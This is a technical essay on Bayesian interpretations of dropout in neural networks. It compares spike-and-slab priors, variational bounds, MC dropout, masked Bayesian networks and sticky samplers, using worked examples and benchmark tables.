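In linear regression the usual model is the spike-and-slab prior. In the version that *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (2026) uses, the slab, which gives the value of a weight that is switched on, is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Suppose the noise variance is 1 and a feature is uncorrelated with the others. Averaging over its weight then multiplies the odds that the feature is on by

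exp( ½ S b² · Sτ²/(1 + Sτ²) ) / √(1 + Sτ²)

where S is the sum of the feature's squared values and b is its least-squares weight. The exponential grows with the improvement in fit. The square root is the standard deviation of the weight before the data divided by its standard deviation after them, which is MacKay's Occam factor turned upside down.

This example reuses the four observations, with y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where the second term is noise. The prior keeps each feature with probability 0.5, and τ is 1. The last column is the standard deviation of the prediction at x₁ = x₂ = 1, excluding measurement noise.

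| Observations | Weights | Inclusion probability of x₁ | Inclusion probability of x₂ | Spread of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fixed at (1, 0.1) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Uncertain | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 40 (ten copies) | Fixed at (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 40 (ten copies) | Uncertain | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With fitted weights, the inclusion probability of the useless feature x₂ slowly rises. When the weights are treated as uncertain, x₂ must improve the fit enough to justify an extra weight, and the same data lower its probability instead. With a thousand copies of the data, x₂ would correctly be included again, because a slope that persists over 4,000 observations is no longer noise. Fitted weights also understate the uncertainty. After 40 observations, the only spread left comes from switching x₂ on or off, although the standard error of a single slope is still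 0.16.

The penalty for including a feature depends on τ, which the modeler has to choose. If τ is 10 instead of 1, even the useful feature x₁ has an inclusion probability of only 0.27 given the four observations.

In linear regression, one can average over the weights exactly and approximate only the posterior over masks, as *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* does. A neural network with hidden layers has no exact formula for this average.

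### Switches in the prior

The equivalence that Nalisnick and colleagues found between dropout and a spike-and-slab prior follows in three lines.

1. Draw a number u from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ₀², and a switch z that is 1 with probability p.
2. The product w = zu is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise normal, so w has a spike-and-slab prior.
3. A hidden unit with output h passes on h · (zu), which equals (hz) · u. Multiplying the weight by the switch is therefore the same as dropping the unit.

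The network's non-linear functions complicated earlier analyses but cause no difficulty here, because the switch only moves from a unit's output to the weights that multiply it. Since each unit has one switch, turning it off sets all the unit's outgoing weights to zero. Statisticians call this grouping automatic relevance determination, a prior that ties the scale of all the weights leaving a unit so that whole units can drop out of the model. Giving every weight its own switch would produce DropConnect, a variant of dropout that removes single connections. Other kinds of noise correspond to other priors. For example, half-Cauchy noise gives the horseshoe prior, which statisticians also use for selecting variables.

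Training then looks for the most probable weights after averaging over the masks. Up to a constant, their log posterior is

log E_z[p(D|z, θ)] − ‖θ‖²/(2σ₀²)

and Jensen's inequality bounds the first term from below by the dropout bound. So dropout plus a penalty on the squared weights, which practitioners call weight decay, maximises a lower bound on the log posterior of the weights. Many people train this way already.

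Weight decay gives θ the prior it lacked in Maeda's model, but training still ends with a single value of θ, which incurs no Occam factor. If switching a unit on made the data less probable than switching it off at the most probable weights, setting its outgoing weights to zero would raise the average likelihood and lower the penalty, so those weights could not be the most probable. The posterior probability that a feature or unit is on is therefore at least its prior probability, as it was without weight decay.

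Dropout without weight decay corresponds to an infinitely wide slab. This is harmless as long as training picks one value of θ. Averaging over the weights, however, would make the square root in the formula above infinite and give every feature an inclusion probability of zero, regardless of the data.

Software usually adds λ‖θ‖² to the average loss per example, which corresponds to a prior variance of σ₀² = 1/(2λT) for T examples. Doubling the data while keeping λ fixed therefore halves the prior variance, perhaps unintentionally.

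Nalisnick and colleagues tested two tighter versions of the bound on seven small regression problems, measuring root-mean-square error on test data. One version draws ten masks and weights their gradients by likelihood, as Noh and colleagues did. The other weights the masks by rank.

| Dataset | Dropout bound | Weighted by likelihood | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
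| Concrete | 4.81 | 4.05 | 3.94 |
| Energy | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Kin8nm | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Power | 4.00 | 3.09 | 3.29 |
| Wine | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Yacht | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

I would not put all of this down to a tighter bound.

The dropout column repeats results that Gal and Ghahramani had published earlier, so the networks being compared did not come from the same code. On the Energy data, where the dropout rate was 0.005, Nalisnick and colleagues found that nearly all the likelihood weights were close to one tenth. The weighted update was therefore almost a plain average over ten masks, yet the error still fell from 1.09 to 0.97. Steadier gradients or differences in implementation seem more likely than the weighting to have caused that drop.

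In the second experiment, each weight had its own mean and variance, and the networks learned a scale for each unit, for each layer, or for both. The version with both kinds of scale had the best average rank among six methods on the same problems, 2.0 against 4.4 for dropout, although dropout had the lowest error on Energy. The error bars overlap considerably, and these networks had shortcut connections, so the comparison only suggests that treating the weights as uncertain helps.

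### Switches in the trial distribution

In Gal and Ghahramani's model, the weights have a normal prior with no spike, and the switches appear only in the trial distribution q, which approximates the posterior over weights. A sample from q is a copy of the matrix M, which has one number for each weight, with the column for each dropped unit set to zero.

The objective has the same form as Maeda's F, with weights in place of masks:

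E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖p(w))

Dropout training again estimates the first term with one random mask per example. The second term becomes weight decay. Under q, a weight equals its entry m with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average square is pm². With a normal prior of variance σ₀², the average of −log p(w) is pm²/(2σ₀²) plus a constant. The rest of the divergence depends on the keep probability p but not on m, so it does not affect training at a fixed dropout rate.

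The training loss is therefore the same as in the spike-and-slab reading, but the trained numbers have a different role.

| Reading | Where the switches are | What the trained weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Maeda | Prior over masks, copied into q | Hyperparameters with no prior |
| Nalisnick and colleagues | Prior over weights | The most probable weights, approximately |
| Gal and Ghahramani | Trial distribution over weights | Parameters of the trial distribution |

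This difference affects overfitting. In Maeda's model, changing θ changes the model and thus its marginal likelihood. In the last reading, the marginal likelihood is fixed because it averages over all weights under a fixed prior. Changing M can only move q closer to the posterior or further from it, so in principle fitting 635,000 numbers would not cause overfitting.

The derivation also ties weight decay to the noise in the data. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani obtain a noise variance of 2Tλσ₀²/p. If λ and σ₀ stay fixed, doubling the dataset size T doubles the implied noise variance, even though the noise in the measurements doesn't depend on how many there are. Users have to lower λ in proportion to 1/T to avoid this.

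### An infinite divergence

The safety argument requires KL(q‖p(w)) to be finite. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) pointed out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that standard theory leaves it undefined when the prior is normal, because q puts all its probability on isolated points and the prior gives every point probability zero.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution. For one weight with a keep probability of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1, the divergence is then as follows.

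| Width of the narrow distributions | KL for m = 1 | KL for m = 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 3.66 | 4.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 5.97 | 6.72 | 0.75 |

As the width shrinks, the divergence grows without limit, but the difference between its values at m = 1 and m = 2 stays fixed at p(2² − 1²)/2, the difference in weight decay. Training still works because it depends only on such differences. Gal's doctoral thesis proposes the other repair, which rounds the prior and q to the same fine grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same limit after the diverging part is subtracted, and named this limit the quasi-KL divergence. It is the average of log(q/prior) under q, where q is a probability and the prior is a density.

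The remaining quasi-KL is not a true divergence. It can be negative, and subtracting it from the average log-likelihood no longer gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For the four observations with y = x₁, suppose x₁ is always on, so that q is a single point m, and its weight has a prior with standard deviation σ₀. The true log marginal likelihood is highest at σ₀ = 0.87, but the objective with the quasi-KL rises steadily as σ₀ shrinks towards zero, and the weight that maximizes it also shrinks to zero. At σ₀ = 0.1 the objective is −0.54, well above the true value of −1.94. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users of MC dropout have had to choose the prior's width on validation data instead of by maximizing the bound.

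A discrete prior over masks avoids this problem because the prior and the trial distribution both put their probability on the same finite list of 2^(n+m) masks. The divergence between them is then an ordinary sum, and in standard dropout it is zero. Hron and colleagues accept that treating only the noise as random gives a valid approximate posterior for the noise, but nothing then regularises θ, which they warn could lead to significant overfitting.

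With a spike-and-slab prior, the divergence between q and the prior is still infinite. The spike matches q's point mass at zero, but the slab gives zero probability to the single value m, where q puts its other point mass. Giving each active weight a continuous distribution in q makes the divergence finite, but the method is then no longer dropout.

Dropout with normally distributed noise has a worse problem. To leave the average weights unpenalised, Kingma and colleagues needed the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. Its total probability is infinite, and Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior's generally is too, because the likelihood at w = 0 is not zero. If the extreme values are cut off, the posterior depends heavily on the cutoffs. For a logistic regression with one weight and a single example, x = 1 with label 1, the average weight under the posterior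 is about 15 if the prior allows sizes from e⁻⁵ to e⁵, and about 1,100 if it allows e⁻¹⁰ to e¹⁰. Hron and colleagues recommend interpreting this method as maximum likelihood with a penalty, which may still work well.

### A thousand points and none of them right

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested MC dropout on a problem whose posterior can be computed exactly. The true function was a sum of ten evenly spaced bumps with random weights, and the measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dropout switches each of the ten weights on or off, so the approximate posterior consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points. None of these points matched the true function, so the approximation gave the true function zero probability. The divergence of the exact posterior from the approximation was infinite, while normal approximations had divergences between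 0.8 and 4.2.

This test is severe because any method that ends with a finite number of networks fails it, no matter how many networks it uses or how well they predict. I think their remark about where the points lie is the stronger objection.

The trained weight vector determines all 1,024 vectors that dropout can produce, since each is the trained vector with some entries set to zero. The approximate posterior therefore has many separate peaks even when the exact posterior has one, and the distance between the peaks depends on the size of the weights rather than on how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

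Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which the model has a prior that favours zero weights and training finds a point estimate of θ. Prediction draws the masks from their prior instead of fitting their distribution to the data. This is almost exactly Maeda's model with q left at the prior. The objection that the truth gets probability zero then no longer applies, because a point estimate does not assign probabilities to other weights. The remaining objection is that neither the masks nor the weights carry any uncertainty learned from the data.

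### Forbidding the masks to learn

Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, started from the opposite end. They took it as the defining feature of dropout that the data never change the distribution of the masks, and asked what a rational learner should believe about the weights under that restriction. Their tool is the extended method of maximum entropy. It picks, among all distributions that satisfy given constraints, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. If the only constraint is the observed data, the result is Bayes' rule. Adding the constraint on the masks gives

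p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · exp( E_z[log p(D|z, θ)] )

The dropout bound replaces the log-likelihood. θ has a proper, continuous posterior, so no singularity arises. The masks keep their prior distribution by assumption.

For linear and softmax regression, the penalty that separates the dropout bound from the scaled network's log-likelihood doesn't depend on the outputs y. The formula therefore gives ordinary Bayesian inference for the scaled network, with a prior that depends on the inputs. Herlau and colleagues likewise describe it as a data-dependent prior that prevents overconfidence when the model is wrong.

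In the four-observation example with p = 0.5, noise variance 1 and a flat prior p(θ), the posterior of w₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. With ten copies of the data, the standard deviation falls to 0.22. At a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the weights shrinks as data accumulate, but the spread over masks does not. However, the scaled prediction at x₁ = 1 settles on 0.5, so the posterior concentrates on weights that give the wrong prediction.

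They reject the more obvious Bayesian model, in which the masks are unknown and inferred from the data, because it would learn which weights to blank out and let each surviving submodel co-adapt. The earlier example with co-adapted features supports this objection when all examples share one mask. The objection is weaker when each example has a fresh mask, because the co-adapted weights then had the lower likelihood.

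On simulated regressions with 20 training points, averaged over 100,000 datasets, their method did about as well as ridge regression, even when many of the features were irrelevant. When they multiplied each feature by a random number before fitting, ridge regression's accuracy fell much more than dropout's, as one would expect because dropout's penalty ignores the scale of the features. They also predicted whether Amazon reviews were positive, using several thousand reviews and more than 100,000 word features in each of four product categories. Dropout lowered the error over a wide range of prior widths.

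### Does a higher marginal likelihood mean better predictions?

All these constructions try to bring the training objective closer to some marginal likelihood. The value of doing so depends on whether the marginal likelihood predicts performance on new data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argued in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it often does not. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, while a user wants to know how probable new data are under the posterior.

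Two slabs can differ in marginal likelihood and still make similar predictions, because the marginal likelihood is a product of predictions made one observation at a time, each using only the observations before it. The early predictions count as much as the late ones. Suppose x₁ is always on, and compare slabs with τ = 1 and τ = 10 on the 40 observations. The log marginal likelihoods are −2.35 and −4.15, so the narrow slab makes the data about six times as probable, but the predictions at x₁ = 1 are 0.98 and 1.00. The wide slab predicted worse on the first observation or two and about as well after that.

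Choosing the model with the higher marginal likelihood can mean choosing the one that predicts worse, as in an example by Lotfi and colleagues. They drew 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies and compared a model with nine frequencies to one with three. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. The smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were about 297 points, although the larger one predicted better from about 50 onwards. A better prior for the larger model, which favoured smaller weights on the higher frequencies, removed the conflict.

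They compared 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimating each one's marginal likelihood with a normal approximation around its trained weights. With a narrow prior, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As they widened the prior, the correlation turned negative, though the accuracies hardly changed. Tuning the prior's width for each layer made the correlation positive again. They also proposed a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early predictions, and it correlated positively with accuracy throughout.

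*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a post from ICLR Blogposts, replies in detail to Lotfi and colleagues. It reports that the code behind one of their neural-network comparisons computed the validation loss, the loss on held-out data, instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues reran the comparison, reported the same qualitative result, and pointed out that most of their other experiments used exact calculations. The two sides still disagree about whether the conditional marginal likelihood works better than a validation loss. According to the post, the validation loss of the averaged predictions did better, and the comparison that favoured the conditional version had used the loss of a single network. In the post's regression with 64 features, the marginal likelihood did not identify the best of three models, and the conditional version did so only after four fifths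 of the data. All these measures agree with unlimited data, but a large network could need an impractical amount before they do.

Other researchers are more favourable. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports Lotfi and colleagues' finding for fixed priors but still calls the marginal likelihood a reasonable way to choose between networks. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile most measures of generalisation are, points to a bound on test error that uses the marginal likelihood of an infinitely wide network. The bound ranks MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and rises as more training labels are wrong. Unlike Maeda's, this marginal likelihood averages over all the weights.

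The more pressing concern for Maeda's version is that fitted quantities can overfit. Lotfi and colleagues trained a Gaussian process with a small neural network as its mean function, choosing the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The network overfitted, and its predictions outside the training range were poor and overconfident, because the mean function does not enter the Occam factor. θ has the same role in Maeda's model. Lotfi and colleagues add that any likelihood is the marginal likelihood of some other model, so using a marginal likelihood as the objective does not by itself prevent overfitting.

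If the prior and q always share the same keep probability p, maximising the dropout bound always selects p = 1, with weights fitted by maximum likelihood. This is because the bound is then an average of log-likelihoods, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. In the four-observation example, the bound at the best weights is −1 for p = 0.5, −0.4 for p = 0.8 and 0 for p = 1. Learning the keep probability requires either a prior that stays fixed while q changes, as in Maeda's second algorithm, or held-out data.

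## How does dropout compare with methods that infer which submodels are probable?

Standard dropout does not estimate which of its submodels are probable given the data. Several other methods do, for hidden units or single weights, but they need much more computation. They also treat the weights as uncertain, so none computes the same average over masks as Maeda's derivation, though they are the closest methods to it that people have run on real networks.

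An early comparison favoured Bayesian inference. In their 2014 journal paper, Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to predict, from about a thousand features, whether cells in different mouse tissues include or skip a given segment of RNA. Overfitting was the main difficulty because there were fewer than 4,000 examples. The score, called code quality, measures in bits how close the predicted probabilities are to the measured ones, and higher is better. A standard network with early stopping scored 440, a network trained with dropout 567, and a Bayesian neural network from earlier work 623. Dropout thus achieved about 70% of the Bayesian network's improvement over the standard network, using thousands of hidden units compared with the Bayesian network's few tens.

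### Sampling masks over hidden units

In *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022, revised 2023), Insung Kong and colleagues give every hidden unit an on/off variable, as dropout does, but a single unknown mask applies to the whole dataset. The weights have a heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, which allows a few large weights.

The prior over masks is very different from dropout's coin flips. The probability that a layer has s active units is proportional to

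exp(−(λ log n)⁵ s²)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a constant. All masks with the same number of active units are equally probable. Wide layers therefore become less probable as the dataset grows. With λ = 0.1, the log prior of eleven active units is only 0.05 below that of ten when n is 20, but 31 below it when n is 50,000. A prior that depends on the number of examples is unorthodox. It allowed Kong and colleagues to prove that the posterior closes in on the true function at nearly the best possible rate, without knowing in advance how smooth the function is. The proof covers fully connected networks but not the image classifiers in their experiments.

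Their algorithm is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that alternates between two steps.

1. Keep the mask fixed and draw new weights with an existing sampler for Bayesian networks.
2. Keep the weights fixed and propose a new mask by switching a few units on or a few units off. Accept it with a probability that depends on how much more or less probable the new mask is than the current one.

Step 2 needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the intractable sum over all masks cancels. In the regression with four observations, at the weights (1, 0.5), mask 10 has a likelihood of 1 and mask 11 a likelihood of 0.607. Suppose the chain proposes flipping one randomly chosen switch at a time. From mask 11, it accepts every proposal to switch x₂ off. From mask 10, it accepts 61% of proposals to switch x₂ back on and 14% of proposals to switch x₁ off. In the long run it spends 55% of its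 time at mask 10, which is that mask's posterior probability, without adding up all four likelihoods.

The choice of proposals matters a great deal in a large network. Kong and colleagues prefer to switch off units whose switches have little effect on the log posterior, as measured by its gradient. They choose uniformly at random which units to switch on, because the weights of inactive units still follow the prior and none of these units looks better than another. This scheme removed unneeded units faster than eight alternatives.

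The 2023 version includes the only comparison with MC dropout. All methods used an 18-layer image classifier and averaged the predictions of five networks. The other two baselines were a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and a method that fitted a trial distribution instead of sampling. The trial-distribution method was the least accurate of all the methods, at 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. All three baselines had some units removed. The negative log-probability is calculated for the correct class, and the calibration error measures the mismatch between the networks' confidence and their actual accuracy. Lower is better for both.

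| | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-probability | Calibration error | Weights left (%) | Computation per prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| MC dropout | 91.8 | 0.525 | 0.020 | 41 | 41 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6 | 0.255 | 0.012 | 13 | 22 |
| Masked Bayesian network | 93.2 | 0.220 | 0.008 | 3 | 12 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| MC dropout | 67.9 | 2.792 | 0.006 | 53 | 54 |
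| Deep ensemble | 73.5 | 1.076 | 0.002 | 20 | 27 |
| Masked Bayesian network | 73.7 | 1.004 | 0.002 | 12 | 18 |

The last two columns are relative to the full classifier. The calibration errors on CIFAR-100 are tiny for every method, probably because the measure averages over 100 classes, most of which get a probability near zero. The methods differ more clearly in log-probability. On CIFAR-100, MC dropout gave the correct class a geometric mean probability of 6%, compared with 37% for the masked network.

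Five masks are very few for MC dropout, though. The expected log-probability of an average over random masks never falls as the number of masks grows, and it rises most when the submodels disagree strongly. More masks would have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot. The masked network also averaged only five samples, but each came from a posterior that already excluded poor masks.

### An inclusion probability for every weight

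Aliaksandr Hubin and Geir Storvik proposed latent binary Bayesian neural networks in 2019. These networks have a spike-and-slab prior and a switch on each weight instead of each unit. Training fits a trial distribution instead of sampling. This distribution has three numbers per weight: the probability that the weight is on, and its mean and standard deviation when it is on. The objective has the same form as Maeda's F, with both weights and switches in place of masks. After training, users can keep only the weights whose inclusion probability exceeds one half, which gives what statisticians call the median probability model.

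In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture so that every hidden layer also receives the input features directly. If the true relationship is linear, training can switch off all the hidden layers and leave a plain linear model. It did so on simulated data with two relevant features, reducing 1,544 weights to the two that mattered.

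The simulation also included an irrelevant feature whose correlation with a relevant one was gradually increased. The basic version of the method left the irrelevant feature out at a correlation of about 0.7, but included it in every run at 0.99, even with 64,000 training examples. Independent switches have trouble with near-duplicates, as in the regression with two identical features. The trial distribution is not the only cause, though, because the linear baselines and a network with a penalty on absolute weights also usually included the irrelevant feature at 0.99.

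The dropout baseline was Concrete Dropout, not dropout at a fixed rate. The figures are medians over ten runs on four classification problems, and those for the input-skip network are for its basic version after pruning.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Input-skip network | 96.5 | 0.146 | 4 |
| | Concrete Dropout | 93.0 | 0.044 | 55 |
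| Mouse proteins | Input-skip network | 99.1 | 0.062 | 140 |
| | Concrete Dropout | 99.1 | 0.008 | 9,282 |
| Facial expressions | Input-skip network | 59.5 | 0.023 | 24 |
| | Concrete Dropout | 64.6 | 0.210 | 10 |
| MNIST | Input-skip network | 96.5 | 0.010 | 1,158 |
| | Concrete Dropout | 98.4 | 0.010 | 90,139 |

The input-skip network was much smaller on three of the four problems, but neither method was consistently more accurate or better calibrated. The breast cancer test set has only 57 cases, so the 3.5-point difference there amounts to two patients. On the regression problem of predicting the age of abalones, Concrete Dropout had a slightly lower error, at 2.06 against 2.08.

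Høyheim and colleagues calculated the weight counts for Concrete Dropout as expected values from the learned dropout rates, and nobody tested pruned networks with those counts. The count of 10 for facial expressions is hard to reconcile with an accuracy well above that of the linear models, which used about 30 weights.

Another version of the method, which lets the weights in a layer depend on one another, reached 96.7% on MNIST with about 890 of 1.3 million weights. Its accuracy was 1.7 points lower and its negative log-probability was worse than Concrete Dropout's (0.129 against 0.086), so it is useful mainly when someone needs a tiny network or wants to trace which pixels affect the prediction.

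### Weights that stick at zero

A fitted trial distribution can be a poor approximation of the posterior, and the usual samplers cannot handle a spike-and-slab prior because they follow gradients and the spike has none. In 2023, Bierkens and colleagues introduced sticky samplers, which avoid this problem. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, October 2026) adapted them to Bayesian neural networks. A piecewise deterministic Markov process moves along a fixed path between random events. In the paper's main sampler, the sticky ZigZag, the path is a straight line.

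1. Every weight moves up or down at a constant speed of 1.
2. When a weight's movement lowers the log posterior, the weight may reverse direction at random. The steeper the fall, the sooner a reversal is likely.
3. A weight that reaches zero stops there for a random time, and then continues in the direction it was going. The average wait is 1/κ, where κ = w · s(0)/(1 − w), w is the prior probability that the weight is on, and s(0) is the density of the slab at zero.
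4. The fraction of time that a weight spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that it is off.

The formula for κ makes the time a weight spends at zero match the prior. With a standard normal slab, w = 0.1 and no data, a weight moves an average of 2.5 units before reaching zero, then stays there for an average of 22.6. It therefore spends 90% of its time at zero, as the prior requires. If the data favour a value of around 2, the weight rarely returns to zero, so this fraction falls.

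The main difficulty is computing when the next reversal happens. The sampler needs an upper limit on the reversal rate over a short stretch of the path, and for a neural network it can only estimate this limit from the rate and its slope at the two ends. The sampler targets the exact posterior as long as the estimated limits hold. It checks them when it proposes a reversal but misses violations in between.

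On the Boston Housing data, Arnstad and colleagues compared the sampler with NUTS, a standard sampler for networks without switches, and with a latent binary network. They measured root-mean-square test error, averaged over five data splits, with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3.

| Method | One layer of 50 units | Three layers of 50 units | Weights at zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, no switches | 2.86 | 2.73 | 0 |
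| Sticky ZigZag, w = 0.3 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 67–69 |
| Sticky ZigZag, w = 0.1 | 3.07 | 2.99 | 86–89 |
| Latent binary network, w = 0.3 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 86–88 |

The sampler predicted better than the latent binary network under the same prior, which suggests that the independent trial distribution loses some accuracy. But switching weights off did not improve the predictions on these data. The experiment had no dropout baseline, and the error of 2.80 that Nalisnick and colleagues quoted for dropout came from different data splits and code, so it shows only that dropout's error is in the same range.

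On the Boston data, the share of weights at zero was also close to the prior value of 1 − w, so the posterior gives little information about how many weights the problem needs. On data about the energy use of buildings, the one-layer network kept more weights than the prior implied, with 50% at zero for w = 0.3 and 62% for w = 0.1. The data can override the prior, but the user's choice of w still largely determines the network's size.

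On MNIST, Arnstad and colleagues started the sticky ZigZag from a trained network that had 98.2% accuracy after they set the smallest 91% of its weights to zero. After about 16 hours of sampling on a graphics processor, the averaged predictions were 98.0% accurate, with 98% of the weights at zero. The calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.016 and the negative log-probability from 0.059 to 0.076. Ordinary training and pruning gave better probabilities with far less computation, though this was a single run that used part of the data at a time, and Arnstad and colleagues do not expect it to have converged.

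Sparsity did help on test images with added noise. Some pixels are blank in every training image, so the data carry no information about the weights attached to them, which keep their prior distribution. Without switches, all of these weights are nonzero and pass on any noise in those pixels. With the spike-and-slab prior, only 5% of them were nonzero, and the network was clearly more robust than the sampled network without switches. An ordinarily trained network was more robust than either.

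### Predictions where there are no data

Averages over a whole test set can hide how a method behaves on inputs unlike the training data, where uncertainty matters most. In December 2025, Djupskås and colleagues tested this in one-dimensional regression, using 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the range of inputs. Gaussian processes and a Bayesian network fitted by sampling became more uncertain in the gap, as they should, because many different functions fit the points on either side. The spread of MC dropout's predictions stayed flat across the gap. Combining dropout networks trained from different random seeds helped.

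This agrees with the theoretical objections to treating the spread of dropout's predictions as posterior uncertainty. Random masks perturb one trained network, and nothing in the procedure makes those perturbations larger where there are no training data. Separately trained networks, by contrast, have to agree near the training data but can differ elsewhere.

The experiment was limited to small networks and a dropout rate of only 0.15, and the methods used different activation functions. Djupskås and colleagues restricted their conclusion to MC dropout as they had implemented it. The low rate alone would make the spread narrow. Under Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for a wide sum of weights, the standard deviation at a rate of 0.15 is about 42% of that at 0.5. But in that formula a higher rate widens the spread in the same proportion everywhere, so it would not make the gap stand out.

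Inferring which weights are on does not by itself improve uncertainty estimates in a gap in the data. Arnstad and colleagues ran a similar test, with 30 training points on each side of a gap and test points across the whole range. The sticky ZigZag had a lower root-mean-square error than NUTS (0.196 against 0.214) but a worse negative log-probability (−0.141 against −0.275, where lower is better). These were single runs, but they suggest that the realistic uncertainty came mainly from averaging over the values of the weights.

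Kong and colleagues found that masks helped in a different setting, where they fitted networks with two layers of 1,000 hidden units to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve. The masked network's 95% intervals contained 95.3% of new points. A sampled network without masks had intervals that contained 98.6%, because they were too wide where the data were sparse. A method can thus be too uncertain as well as too confident, and both tests are needed to tell which.

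### When is the posterior worth its cost?

The gain from inferring the structure seems to depend on how oversized the network is. On the Boston data, which have only about 450 training examples, switches on single weights slightly raised the error of networks with layers of 50 units. Masks lowered the error of a sampled network from 2.94 to 2.78 with two layers of 100 units, and from 3.41 to 2.90 with two layers of 1,000 units. The studies used different priors, splits and kinds of switch, so the trend is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because removing weights can help more when the prior spreads over a million of them.

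Even then, the masked network with 1,000 units per layer did no better than the one with 100. Trying a few network sizes could give much of the same benefit without a sampler. A sampler can, however, choose a different width for each layer, which would take many trial runs to match.

For accuracy and calibration, the main competitor to methods that infer probable submodels is a deep ensemble rather than dropout. An ensemble has no posterior over submodels and weights its members equally. In 2022 experiments, Kong and colleagues compared their masked network with full-size ensembles and with a sampled network without masks.

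| | Deep ensemble | Sampled network, no masks | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 94.5 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 75.1 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

On four small regression problems, the masked network had a lower error than the ensemble on three and a better log-probability on three, but most of the differences were about as large as the standard errors. Its clear advantage was its smaller size. On CIFAR-10, it kept 8% of the full classifier's weights and needed 27% of its computation per prediction. On CIFAR-100, it kept 25% of the weights and needed 39% of the computation. The ensembles with fewer units in the 2023 table lost some accuracy and still needed more computation than the masked networks.

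Inferring which submodels are probable takes a lot of computation. For the small Boston network, Arnstad and colleagues gave the sticky sampler a million gradient evaluations, while fitting a single network took 20,000 training steps on the same data. Five separately trained networks would need a tenth as many gradients and could train in parallel. At prediction time, the sampler averages 4,000 sets of weights. A sampler run on a laptop took about 30 minutes for the small network and up to four and a half hours for the one with three layers. NUTS was more efficient than the ZigZag, by a factor of 20 to 50 for estimating the noise level, but it cannot set weights to zero. Kong and colleagues likewise say that training with their sampler takes more computation than fitting a trial distribution.

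The extra training computation seems justified when examples are scarce and errors have serious consequences, as in the genetics problem, or when a network will make so many predictions that a smaller one saves more computation than training used. It can also be justified when the goal is to find which inputs matter, provided the inputs are not near-duplicates. For better probabilities on a standard image benchmark, a deep ensemble takes less computation. If there is only enough computing power to train one network, dropout is still an option, but the spread of its predictions is a poor guide to uncertainty far from the data.

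None of these studies tests the posterior over masks on its own. Kong and colleagues sample the weights along with the masks, so part of their advantage over MC dropout may come from the weights. A direct test would fix the weights of one network trained with dropout, sample masks using step 2 of their algorithm, and compare the predictions with those from the same number of random masks.
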